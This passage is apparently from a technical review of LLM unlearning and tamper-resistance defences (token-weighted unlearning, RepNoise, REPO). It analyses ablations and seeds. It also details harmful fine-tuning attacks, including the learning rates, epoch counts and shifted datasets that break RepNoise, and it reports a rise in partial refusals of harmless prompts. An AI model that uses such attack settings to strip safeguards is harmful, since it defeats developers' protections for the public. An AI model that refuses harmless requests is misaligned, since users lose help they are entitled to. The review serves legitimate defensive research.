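If masking the author's name lowers the probability of "Love" from 0.6 to 0.02, its $\Delta$ is 3.4. If "wrote" falls from 0.95 to 0.90, its $\Delta$ is only 0.05. They rescale these values and the entropy of each prediction to run from 0 to 1 within each answer, and combine them:

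$$\phi_t = 0.7\,\bar\Delta_t + 0.3\,\bar H_t$$

Hard selection gives a weight of 1 to the top 20% of tokens in each answer and 0 to the rest. Soft weighting gives every token a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_t/0.5}$, with the weights summing to 1. Since $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, no token can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, so soft weighting still applies much of the forget loss to structural tokens.

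The score measures how much a token's prediction depends on the question's nouns, which can differ from how much the token reveals about the secret. Masking "Aysha Al-Hashim" would also make the name hard to predict in the answer, because the model could no longer copy it from the question. If the name's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.01, its $\Delta$ would be 4.6, the largest in the sentence. "Inspired" would remain easy to predict after "Love", so its $\Delta$ would be close to zero. Hard selection would then choose "Al-Hashim" and "Love".

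### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou justify selection by dividing each token's gradient $g_t$ into two parts. One lies in a set of weight directions $U$ that remove the targeted knowledge, and the other lies at right angles to it. They assume that, on average, the gradients of knowledge-carrying tokens lie entirely in $U$ and those of all other tokens entirely outside it. The signal in a weighted gradient $\sum_t w_t g_t$ is its squared length inside $U$, and the noise is its squared length outside. For an answer of $T$ tokens, they show that

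$$\text{expected noise} \le \big(1 + c\,(T-1)\big)\sum_t w_t^2\, n_t$$

where $n_t$ is the expected noise of a single token's gradient and $c$ limits how strongly the noise of different tokens correlates.

Suppose a nine-word answer contains two secret words, and each word contributes one unit of uncorrelated noise. Ordinary ascent has nine units of noise, and ascent with a perfect mask has two. Both keep the whole signal, so the mask improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 4.5. In general, the claimed improvement is proportional to the length of the answer divided by the number of secret tokens.

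Most of this conclusion follows directly from the assumption about $U$, which makes structural tokens useless for forgetting by definition. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the noise, and a smaller upper bound does not prove that the noise is smaller. Selection does not always preserve a strong signal either, because the gradients of two secret words can point in opposite directions within $U$ and cancel. In the Al-Hashim example, the rule would discard the signal from "Inspired". The argument explains why accurate selection could help, but it does not show that masking nouns selects accurately.

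### Results on TOFU and WMDP

Wu and Zhou added their weights to four forget losses. The table shows hard selection with Llama-2-7B, using the base model for TOFU's 10% split and the chat model for WMDP. The TOFU columns measure extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can reproduce word for word when given the part before it. Each cell gives the result without selection, then with it.

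| Forget loss | TOFU: forgotten | TOFU: retained | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 to 0.07 | 0.42 to 0.63 | 42.2 to 42.1 | 27.4 to 23.2 | 51.6 to 52.3 |
| WGA | 0.13 to 0.09 | 0.64 to 0.68 | 38.4 to 36.5 | 26.1 to 24.6 | 53.2 to 53.8 |
| NPO | 0.21 to 0.08 | 0.47 to 0.66 | 34.7 to 32.8 | 25.5 to 24.8 | 54.8 to 56.9 |
| RMU | 0.17 to 0.07 | 0.30 to 0.43 | 36.3 to 35.6 | 29.9 to 25.4 | 50.3 to 54.1 |

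Selection improved every score in the table, but the gains on biology were at most two points, and the paper doesn't report variation across repeated runs. Results for Qwen-3-8B followed the same pattern, with somewhat larger gains on MMLU. Hard selection also retained more than soft weighting in all 12 TOFU comparisons, across three models and four losses. In a separate test, selecting 60% of the tokens instead of 20% weakened both retention and forgetting.

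The total weight of the forget loss differs among these versions. For a nine-word answer, it is 9 without selection, about 2 with hard selection and 1 with soft weighting. A weaker forget loss could explain the better retention, but not the stronger forgetting. The RMU baseline may be weak, since Wu and Zhou applied it at layers 14 to 16, whereas Yüce and colleagues chose layer 4 in their TOFU search on a Llama model of similar size.

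Neither ATWU nor masking attribution has been tested against fine-tuning attacks. Wu and Zhou warn that concentrating the loss on a few tokens may leave traces that such attacks could exploit.

### Harmful know-how made of harmless steps

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard unlearning works when the target is isolated from other knowledge, as in TOFU, but damages related harmless tasks in subjects with both good and bad uses. In an early example from *Eraser* (2024), Llama-2 gave only a vague answer about the uses of potassium nitrate after unlearning bomb-making text, whereas the original model had listed nine. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) points to the opposite failure, in which a model rebuilds a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept.

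No published experiment tests the separation assumption on such text, so this argument rests on the definition alone. Whether the assumption holds for "You should cut the alarm wire" depends heavily on the retain set. If that set contains only Wikipedia articles, a flexible enough network could learn to treat the burglary prompt as an exception. Every word of the answer would then have a conflict near zero, and retain conflict could not separate them. If the retain set includes the refusal "You should not do that" to the same prompt, "You" and "should" have a real conflict and the other four words do not. The assumption then holds, but retain conflict selects the same words as removing the opening that the answer and the refusal share.

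Suppose the retain set also contains the same instructions for a homeowner with a faulty alarm. A network that can reliably tell the two requests apart can still suppress the burglary answer without much conflict with the retain objective. If it cannot, every token conflicts strongly with that objective and none is specific to the forget set. ATWU's budget penalty would still push the method to select some tokens.

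Collateral damage also depends on the network itself. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies how much structure the forget and retain knowledge share inside a model. As its title states, more sharing leads to more damage, although the training changes that produced the sharing may have altered other properties too. Retain conflict does not fully capture this effect, because it is based on the best model that any weights could give, and training may never reach that model from an entangled starting point.

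Conflict can also depend on a combination of tokens. Suppose the network can suppress either "cut" or "wire" after the burglary prompt with little effect on the retain set, but suppressing both would disrupt a procedure for disarming alarms that the retain set needs. Suppose each word has a conflict of 0.1 alone and the pair has 1.0, while "the" has 0.9 alone and 0.95 with either word. If "cut" and "wire" are both forget-specific, $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.0, and "the" does not exceed it. If only "cut" is forget-specific, "wire" would need a conflict above 0.1, but it has exactly 0.1. The assumption therefore holds only when all three words are on the same side, so it cannot identify which of them to unlearn. With a budget of two tokens, the objective would choose "the" and one of the other words, because that pair has a lower conflict than "cut" and "wire".

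Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, define the target as the association between a question and its answer instead of as a set of words. They represent it by the model's prediction at the first token that carries the answer, such as "Carrie" in a reply about Stephen King's first published novel. This makes the role of the question explicit but still requires a token that carries the knowledge. They limit their work to facts about entities. They also criticise earlier reinforcement-learning methods for giving every token the same reward, based on the whole response. That criticism is reasonable for "Carrie", but for a burglary plan whose steps are each harmless alone, judging the whole response may be the only way to identify the harm.

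## RepNoise: what happens when the layer-wise loss or the token mask is removed

Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise on labels for whole responses, and added a token mask only to exclude the text that a harmful and a harmless response share. The method is a defence against an attacker who downloads a model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it on harmful answers until it complies. The developer cannot intervene after release, so the protection has to be in the weights. RepNoise is meant to make harmful training take more steps than the attacker can run, while the model keeps its ordinary abilities and can still learn harmless tasks.

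### The retain, noise and ascent terms

Each training example consists of a harmful question with a harmful answer, and the same question with a refusal. RepNoise minimises

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_{\text{noise}}\,L_{\text{noise}} - \lambda_{\text{ascent}}\log \bar c$$

The retain loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the text with the refusal, and $\bar c$ is the cross-entropy on the harmful text, averaged over all layers. The noise loss pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful text towards random noise. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples:

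$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(n,n')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,n)}$$

Here $a$ stands for the model's vectors, $n$ for vectors of Gaussian noise, and each bar for an average over pairs. The function $k$ is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The distance is zero when both sets follow the same distribution. RMU, by contrast, pulls all forget text towards a single fixed vector.

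The argument for the noise term comes from information theory. A model's output depends on its input only through the vectors computed in between, so the output can't contain more information about the input than those vectors do. If the vectors for harmful text were pure noise, they would contain no information about that text for an attacker to use.

However, the loss tests a weaker condition. It compares a batch of vectors with a batch of noise, and the batch can have the right overall distribution while each vector still encodes its own text. A network that gave every harmful sentence its own random-looking vector would achieve a low noise loss without losing any information, so a low noise loss is not evidence that the information is gone.

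### Ascent at every layer, under a logarithm

The ascent term applies the model's output matrix at every layer, like the general layer-wise loss, but to a different vector. Rosati and colleagues use what each layer's feed-forward network computes, before the layer adds it to the running hidden state. If $m_t^{(l)}$ is that vector at position $t$, the loss on harmful token $y_t$ at layer $l$ is

$$c_t^{(l)} = -\log\big[\text{softmax}(W m_{t-1}^{(l)})\big]_{y_t}$$

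They chose this vector because the full hidden state resembles that of the layer below, and this vector worked better than those from the other places they tried. However, the final hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the attention and feed-forward parts add. The ascent term directly penalises the feed-forward contributions to "wire", but not those from attention.

In practice, plain ascent came to dominate the other terms, so RepNoise takes the logarithm of the average loss $\bar c$. The gradient of $\log \bar c$ is the gradient of $\bar c$ divided by $\bar c$, so the term weakens as the harmful text becomes less likely, though it still has no minimum. Suppose each step of plain ascent raises the loss on an improbable word by 1. After 200 steps, the loss is about 200. With the logarithm, each step raises the loss by $1/\bar c$, so it is only about 20 after 200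 steps.

Because the logarithm is taken of the average over layers, a change in the loss at one layer rescales the gradient at all the others. In the earlier four-layer example, the losses on "wire" were 9, 6, 1 and 0.5, which gives a multiplier of $1/4.1$, or 0.24. If the loss at the last layer rises to 10, the multiplier falls to 0.15 at every layer, including layer 3, where "wire" is still likely. So a late correction, which a layer-wise loss should discourage, weakens the gradient that discourages it.

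The paper is inconsistent about the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The main equation and the appendix on probes put $\beta$ on the ascent term, while the printed algorithm and the appendix on ablations put it on the noise term. The main experiments used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, so one term's coefficient was a thousand times the other's, but the paper leaves unclear which. The ablations fit the algorithm's version somewhat better, because removing the ascent term did more damage than removing the noise term. This evidence is inconclusive, since a term with a small coefficient can still have a large gradient.

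Defending Llama-2-7B-chat with 10,000 pairs took 1 hour and 52 minutes on four A40 GPUs, compared with 26 minutes for an attack with 10,000 examples. Peak memory per GPU was 26.4 GB for the defence and 20.8 GB for the attack. Rosati and colleagues attribute the extra time largely to passing every layer's vectors through the output matrix in turn. Processing two texts per example must also account for some of it.

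### Which tokens the mask covers

The mask excludes the question because the harmful and harmless sequences both begin with it, and Rosati and colleagues did not want to apply ascent or noise to the part that the refusal also needs. This is especially important for the noise term: the question's internal vectors are identical in both sequences, so turning them into noise would also disturb what the model uses to refuse.

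The exact rule is less clear. The ablation appendix describes a mask over the harmful question. The implementation appendix says that the mask is simply the tokens that a pair has in common, and the algorithm writes it as the intersection of the harmful and harmless batches. Suppose the harmful answer is "You should cut the alarm wire" and the refusal is "You should leave the wire alone". These descriptions allow at least four sets of token weights for the harmful answer:

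| What the mask removes | You | should | cut | the | alarm | wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The question and the shared opening | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any token that matches at the same position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any token found anywhere in both texts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last rule would exempt "wire", which is part of the harmful content. The printed algorithm also multiplies the harmful batch by the mask of shared tokens. Taken literally, this would keep those tokens and discard the harmful ones, which contradicts the text and is presumably a notation error.

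The paper's example pair is about picking pockets. The refusal opens with "I can't satisfy your request" and the harmful answer with "Here are some tips". For pairs like this, the first three rules would remove almost the same tokens, nearly all of them in the question, so removing the mask mainly tests whether the forget loss should cover the prompt. Yao and colleagues had already found, without pairing responses, that a loss on the answer alone was more effective. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about ordinary words that harmful and harmless answers share.

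### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues defended Llama-2-7B-chat with 10,000 pairs, each containing a harmful answer from BeaverTails and a refusal generated by Llama-2-7B-chat. They kept only refusals that a classifier judged safe. They then attacked the defended model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates. After each attack, the model answered 300 unseen harmful questions, and a small classifier scored every answer for harmfulness. This classifier had an F1 score of 0.87 against human labels.

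In the strongest of these tests, with 10,000 examples and a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, average harmfulness was 0.12 with RepNoise and 0.73 without a defence. Gradient ascent alone and ascent with a retain loss, a combination the paper calls adversarial loss, both scored 0.77. The best competing defence, Security Vectors, scored 0.66, even though it requires the defender to control the attacker's training. GPT-4o-mini judged the same kind of answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave the attacked models an average of 1.8 with RepNoise and 4.3 without, so the result does not depend on one classifier.

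The defender had trained on the same examples as the attacker, which Rosati and colleagues call a best case. In a separate run, they defended with 5,000 examples and attacked with 5,000 others, and harmfulness stayed between 0.08 and 0.12. When they left one of five categories of harm, such as privacy or violence, out of the defence and attacked with that category, no score exceeded 0.14.

General ability changed little. Scores on MMLU and six other benchmarks moved by at most 0.02, and the defended model learned five harmless text-to-data tasks as well as the original. But it fully complied with 71% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 88%, mostly because partial refusals rose from 4% to 17%. The paper calls the increase in refusals small, which understates the 17-point drop in compliance.

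### The ablations

Rosati and colleagues ablated RepNoise by training versions with one or two parts missing and repeating the attacks. They label these rows "w mask", "w layer-wise" and so on, but the captions and discussion show that "w" means "without". Each column heading gives the attack's learning rate and number of examples, and lower scores are better.

| Version | $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $6\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $8\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $8\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 |
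|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Full RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Without the mask | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Without layer-wise ascent | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Without either | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Without the noise term | 0.08 | – | – | – | 0.32 | 0.71 |
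| Without the ascent term | 0.77 | – | – | – | 0.76 | 0.74 |

In the strongest test, every incomplete version of RepNoise is roughly as harmful as the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that all the parts are necessary. They attribute the mask's effect to conflicting gradients on the question tokens.

The results support layer-wise ascent more consistently than the token mask. Without layer-wise ascent, harmfulness was at least 0.38 after every attack, although the model kept some resistance to the weaker attacks. From the description, this version still seems to have applied the noise loss at every layer, so it does not test a defence that acts only on the output.

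Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. Without its noise term, RepNoise combines a retain loss with layer-wise ascent. The adversarial loss in the main results also combines a retain loss with ascent, but apparently only at the output. With 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate, the layer-wise version scored 0.32 and the output version 0.77. With 10,000 examples, the scores were 0.71 and 0.77, so layer-wise ascent alone delayed the attack but did not stop a longer one.

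The ascent term was necessary in these runs. With only the retain and noise terms, the model reached 0.77 after the weakest attack, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model, so training with these two terms made the model easier to corrupt. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise without ascent may discard irrelevant details of the input and leave a compact representation that is easier to learn from.

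Results without the mask are hard to interpret because harmfulness does not consistently rise with the strength of the attack. At a learning rate of $6\times10^{-5}$, harmfulness was 0.67 after 1,000 examples and 0.00 after 10,000. At $8\times10^{-5}$, it was 0.09 after 1,000 examples and 0.74 after 10,000. If removing the mask simply weakened the defence, stronger attacks should do at least as much damage as weaker ones.

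The averages fit the theory of gradient conflict, which predicts that shared tokens do more harm under layer-wise ascent because a retain loss at the output has no matching terms at the lower layers. Averaged over the six attacks, removing the mask raised harmfulness from 0.11 to 0.37 with layer-wise ascent and from 0.55 to 0.61 without it. But a model that already scores 0.55 has little room to get worse, and the increase with layer-wise ascent comes entirely from three of the six attacks.

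A more serious problem is that the ablation reports only harmfulness, while the mask is meant to protect the model's understanding of requests and its ability to refuse them properly. A conflict over the question should damage both. Harmfulness before the attacks was 0.05 for all three versions, which lack the mask, layer-wise ascent or both. The ablation gives no MMLU scores, false refusal rates or retain loss for any of them.

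### Random seeds, settings and broken text

Rosati and colleagues used one random seed, 42, for their main results. They found the settings in a search over five values of $\alpha$, six of $\beta$, seven learning rates and three numbers of epochs, or 630 combinations if they tried them all. They then report what happens to the complete method when a single setting changes. All of these scores come from the strongest test:

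| Change to full RepNoise | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Random seed 7 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 | 0.77 |
| Defence learning rate $4\times10^{-5}$ instead of $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.74 |
| Two epochs of defence instead of one | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.001 | 0.38 |
| $\beta = 0.0001$ | 0.75 |
| $\beta = 4$ | 0.65 |
| 5,000 pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.00 |
| 2,500 pairs | 0.68 |
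| 1,000 pairs | 0.73 |

Eight of the ten changes to the chosen settings produced a score of 0.65 or more, even though all eight versions kept both the mask and layer-wise ascent. The ablated versions scored between 0.65 and 0.78. We would therefore expect a failure of this size from almost any change to the settings, whether or not the removed part was useful. The comparison also favours the full method if, as seems likely, only its settings were tuned.

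If two-thirds of complete runs fail the strongest test, then three runs with irrelevant changes would all fail about 30% of the time, assuming that the runs are independent. The paper also contradicts itself here. Its table shows seed 17 failing, but according to its text, that seed resisted even three epochs of attack at this learning rate. If the text is right, only one seed in three failed, and the figure drops to about 4%. That would be better evidence that the ablations as a group made a difference, but still not that removing the mask in particular did.

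The attack with 1,000 examples at $6\times10^{-5}$ gives the best evidence that the mask and layer-wise ascent matter. All three seeds of the full method resisted it, scoring between 0.09 and 0.12, while the method scored 0.67 without the mask, 0.55 without layer-wise ascent and 0.60 without either. However, three successes out of three are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The version without the mask also resisted a stronger attack, so its failure on the weaker one may have been due to chance.

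More seeds would help, but the strongest test needs many of them because the full method fails it so often. If two-thirds of full-method runs fail and every run without the mask fails, showing this difference at the 5% level would take about 15 runs of each version. At the reported running times, that is roughly 70 hours on the same four processors, which is reasonable because the method's design depends on the answer.

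Randomness may enter during the attack as well as the defence. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which presents TAR, describes repeating the same attack five times on one defended model, with the training examples in a different order each time. The results were consistent for the first 500 steps and then diverged. The RepNoise paper does not specify whether its seeds changed the defence, the attack or both, so a proper replication would have to vary each separately.

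Low scores can be misleading, because the classifier also gives low scores to nonsense. In a wider sweep of learning rates, Rosati and colleagues mark the defended model's output as incoherent at $4\times10^{-5}$ and $7\times10^{-5}$, where its harmfulness was 0.00. Incoherent output probably also explains the score of 0.00 without the mask, and may explain the 0.00 with 5,000 pairs.

Tests on other models show that a low harmfulness score can be misleading. After the same attack, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.00 and Qwen-4B scored 0.02. But when asked about stealing corn, the Llama model replied in fluent English that this was theft, while the Qwen model wrote repetitive nonsense about corn. A developer who only wants to frustrate attackers might accept either outcome, but an incoherent model does not show that the defence removed harmful knowledge selectively. *Limits of Convergence-Rate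 Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which tests the public RepNoise model among others, separately marks defences that work by making the model collapse, whatever their harmfulness score.

### Frozen layers, weight distances and probes

The ablations show at most that the parts of RepNoise help. Rosati and colleagues propose that the parts help because the defence removes harmful information at every depth. To test this, they froze some layers during the defence and then attacked the model with all its layers trainable.

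| Frozen during the defence | $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output matrix | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing the earliest layers removed all resistance. Freezing the output matrix made no difference, so training was not satisfying the layer-wise loss merely by rewriting that matrix.

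The row for the last layer is suspicious. The version with only that layer frozen failed the middle test with a score of 0.67, but the version with layers 20 to 31 frozen passed with 0.13, even though those layers include the last one (Llama-2-7B's layers run from 0 to 31). Chance is the simplest explanation, and it could also explain the failure for layers 10 to 20.

Freezing layers 0 to 10 also prevents the loss terms at those layers from training any layer, whereas every loss term can still train at least one layer when layers 20 to 31 are frozen. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the early layers matter because of the loss computed there or because training has to change their weights.

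Rosati and colleagues measured how far each layer's weights lay from those of an undefended model that had been successfully attacked. For the adversarial loss, the largest distances were in the last layers, while the distances for RepNoise were more even. This supports the idea, discussed earlier, that training on an output loss tends to change mainly the late layers, at least for this model and this objective. But because the reference model had been attacked, the distances combine changes from the defence with changes from the attack, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain what the changes mean.

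A logit-lens measurement on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts showed a similar pattern. The adversarial loss lowered the probability of harmful text mainly towards the last layer, while RepNoise lowered it fairly evenly across layers. However, RepNoise trains on almost exactly this quantity, so an even reduction mainly confirms that training worked. Patil and colleagues' defence had also flattened the logit-lens readings, yet a reworded question could still extract the answer.

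The probe results go against the explanation. Rosati and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the average activations at each layer to tell harmful from harmless BeaverTails texts. The probes were significantly less accurate for a RepNoise model with $\beta = 4$ than for the original model, which the paper presents as a sign of removed information. With $\beta = 0.001$, which the main results use, average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than for the original model, a difference that was not significant ($p = 0.065$).

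The setting that reduced the probes' accuracy failed the strongest test, with a harmfulness of 0.65, while the setting that passed, with 0.12, left the probes' accuracy almost unchanged. If the other settings were the same, the model with less readable information about harm was easier to corrupt, so whatever the probes detect cannot explain the resistance. The confusion over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also makes it unclear which term removes the information. The paper suggests that the ascent term may do so, but if $\beta$ weights the noise term, the noise term is responsible.

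A probe of this kind is also a poor test of noising in principle, because high accuracy could be a sign of success. If RepNoise turned only harmful text into noise, a classifier could separate harmful from harmless text perfectly by recognising the noise.

### Shifted datasets and later tests

Attacking with a different dataset better tests whether the knowledge is gone. HEX-PHI contains 330 harmful questions similar to those in BeaverTails, but they come from another source and include some new categories, such as malware. Rosati and colleagues defended the model with BeaverTails, then attacked it for 25 epochs with 100 HEX-PHI questions and harmful answers. Harmfulness rose to 0.74, compared with 0.06 when the same attack used 100 BeaverTails examples.

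An attacker needed just 100 examples, as long as they came from a different source from the defence's training data. So few examples could hardly have taught the model about all the topics it then answered harmfully, so most of that knowledge must have survived the defence. Adding the other 230 HEX-PHI questions to the defence's training data reduced harmfulness to 0.01, which suggests that RepNoise blocks training on text similar to its own training set. The results for the withheld BeaverTails categories fit this reading, because those categories shared a source and style with the rest.

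A larger shift between the defence and attack data gave a similar result. When the model was defended with BeaverTails and then attacked with toxic sentence completions at the lowest learning rate, its toxicity was 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model. At the two higher learning rates, the defended model was only slightly less toxic than the undefended one.

RepNoise also depended on earlier safety training. On the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no such training, it lowered harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08. An attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate then raised harmfulness to 0.63, whereas the defended chat model stayed at 0.12. If the defence had removed the ability to write harmful answers, it should not matter much whether the model had already learned to refuse. In their slides, Rosati and colleagues list the need for an already safe model as a limitation.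 They also warn, on the main results slide, that RepNoise can be broken.

The main paper reports two attacks that break RepNoise on BeaverTails itself. Raising the learning rate to $3\times10^{-4}$ with 10,000 examples gave a harmfulness of 0.74, and at $8\times10^{-5}$ a second epoch was enough to break the defence. Even so, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes RepNoise as the only method in its comparison that kept harmfulness low in every attack setting. It also repeats a criticism that current evaluations may overestimate how well such persistent defences work.

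An independent test supports both the resistance and its limits. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, attacked three defended versions of Llama-2-7B with harmful BeaverTails examples. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. Their own defence, BECON, tries to flatten the harmful loss around the released weights. The scores are percentages of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful, and the two sets of attacks share their first row:

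| Attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 epochs | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 epochs | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 epochs | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| Learning rate $10^{-4}$ | 55.8 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| Learning rate $10^{-3}$ | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

RepNoise resisted moderate attacks best, beating BECON at 20 and 50 epochs and at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. But its resistance failed abruptly when that learning rate was doubled, and its score rose from 9.6 to 54.5. Under the heaviest attacks, all three defences scored within four points of each other. Nguyen and colleagues tested only the complete method, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* used the public model, so neither study adds evidence about the mask or layer-wise ascent.

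They do raise doubts about the theory behind RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues argue that larger gradients on harmful text make a harmful model harder to reach. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for losses with a simple bowl shape, that smaller gradients guarantee slower progress. Their result agrees with ordinary gradient descent, where a small step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss by about

$$\eta\,\|\nabla L\|^2$$

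so a steep loss falls faster than a flat one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* suggests in passing that RepNoise may work by reducing the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

If that is right, RepNoise leaves the model on a flat stretch of the harmful loss, where an attacker makes little progress until the steps are large or numerous enough to leave it. This would explain why RepNoise fails suddenly at higher learning rates and why the probes found nearly as much information as before. It could also explain the failure on the shifted dataset, since a region that is flat for BeaverTails may not be flat for HEX-PHI. Measuring the gradient of the harmful loss on both datasets, with and without layer-wise ascent, would test this explanation directly.

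## REPO: token-level erasure with a loss at the final layer

Representation erasure-based preference optimisation (REPO) computes its forget loss only from the output of the last transformer block. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) still report changes deep in the network, and less toxic language after relearning than with any of the methods they compare it with. These results are hard to reconcile with the view behind RepNoise that lasting removal requires a loss at every layer.

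### From paired text to a reversed gradient

REPO trains on pairs of continuations that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built to study DPO in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They prompted GPT-2 with sentences from Wikipedia and had it continue each one twice, producing 24,576 pairs. For the harmless continuation, the model always chose its most likely next token. For the toxic one, a technique called PPLM shifted the model's activations towards features identified as toxic by a linear probe. The two continuations therefore differ in generation method as well as toxicity, and a classifier could learn to recognise the method instead.

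In each training step, the language model processes the prompt followed by each continuation. A small two-layer classifier takes the final-layer hidden state at each token $t$ and outputs $q_t$, the probability that the state came from the toxic sequence. The classifier's loss is $-\log q_t$ on toxic text and $-\log(1-q_t)$ on harmless text, averaged over all tokens, including those in the prompt.

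The classifier updates its own weights to lower this loss. Its gradient reaches the language model through a gradient reversal layer, which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines by two deliberately incompatible rules:

$$R(h) = h, \qquad \frac{dR}{dh} = -I$$

The layer passes the hidden state forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The classifier thus learns to tell the two kinds of text apart while the language model learns to defeat it. With a KL term that holds the model's predictions on the prompt and the harmless continuation near the original's, the language model minimises

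$$\alpha L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)L_{\text{class}}$$

The GPT-2 runs used $\alpha = 0.2$, so one loss had four times the weight of the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which loss had the larger weight. Its main equation puts $\alpha$ on the retain loss, while its list of settings defines $\alpha$ as the weight of the classifier loss.

The reversed gradient pushes toxic states to resemble harmless ones and harmless states to resemble toxic ones. The retain loss counteracts the change to the harmless states. The output matrix and the classifier take the same vector as input, so preserving the predictions on harmless text also largely preserves its final states, and most of the change has to occur in the toxic states. With a classifier at a middle layer, the retain loss would protect the harmless states less, because later layers could compensate for changes to them.

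The best possible classifier would output

$$q^*(h) = \frac{p_{\text{toxic}}(h)}{p_{\text{toxic}}(h) + p_{\text{harmless}}(h)}$$

where each $p$ is the density of hidden states pooled over all prompts and positions. A model that fully defeats this classifier has made the two pools identical. It need not have matched each toxic continuation to the harmless continuation of the same prompt, although Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe the effect in those terms. Pairing still helps, because both pools contain the same prompts and the classifier cannot succeed by recognising a topic.

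### Where the two hidden states are identical

REPO has no token mask, so the classifier also sees the prompt and any opening that the two continuations share. Suppose REPO trained on the house-breaking pair, "You should cut the alarm wire" and "You should not do that". The classifier gives the shared hidden state at "should" the same $q$ both times, but the labels are opposite. The derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to its logit is $q-1$ for the harmful copy and $q$ for the refusal, which add up to

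$$2q - 1$$

At $q = 0.5$ the two gradients cancel for every weight in the language model. A well-trained classifier will output 0.5 for a shared token because it has seen the same vector equally often with each label. The classifier therefore has much of the effect of a token mask, without anyone having to decide which tokens are shared.

The table shows which way a step by the language model moves the classifier's logit. A negative value means the step makes the state look more harmless.

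| Hidden state | $q$ | From the harmful answer | From the refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "should", classifier balanced | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| "should", classifier slightly wrong | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| "cut", classifier unsure | 0.5 | −0.5 | – | −0.5 |
| "cut", classifier confident | 0.99 | −0.01 | – | −0.01 |

The balance at shared tokens is unstable. If the classifier's output drifts to 0.6, the language model changes the state in a way that moves the output further from 0.5, for reasons unrelated to toxicity, until the classifier's training corrects the error. The retain loss limits this effect. Sequences of unequal length also upset the balance, as they do under gradient ascent.

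The last row shows a different weakness, which is that the push is smallest on the tokens the classifier recognises most confidently, unless the classifier's logit changes very steeply with the hidden state. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) describes the objective behind gradient reversal as vulnerable to vanishing gradients for this reason. A small classifier trained alongside the model may avoid the problem by never becoming very confident.

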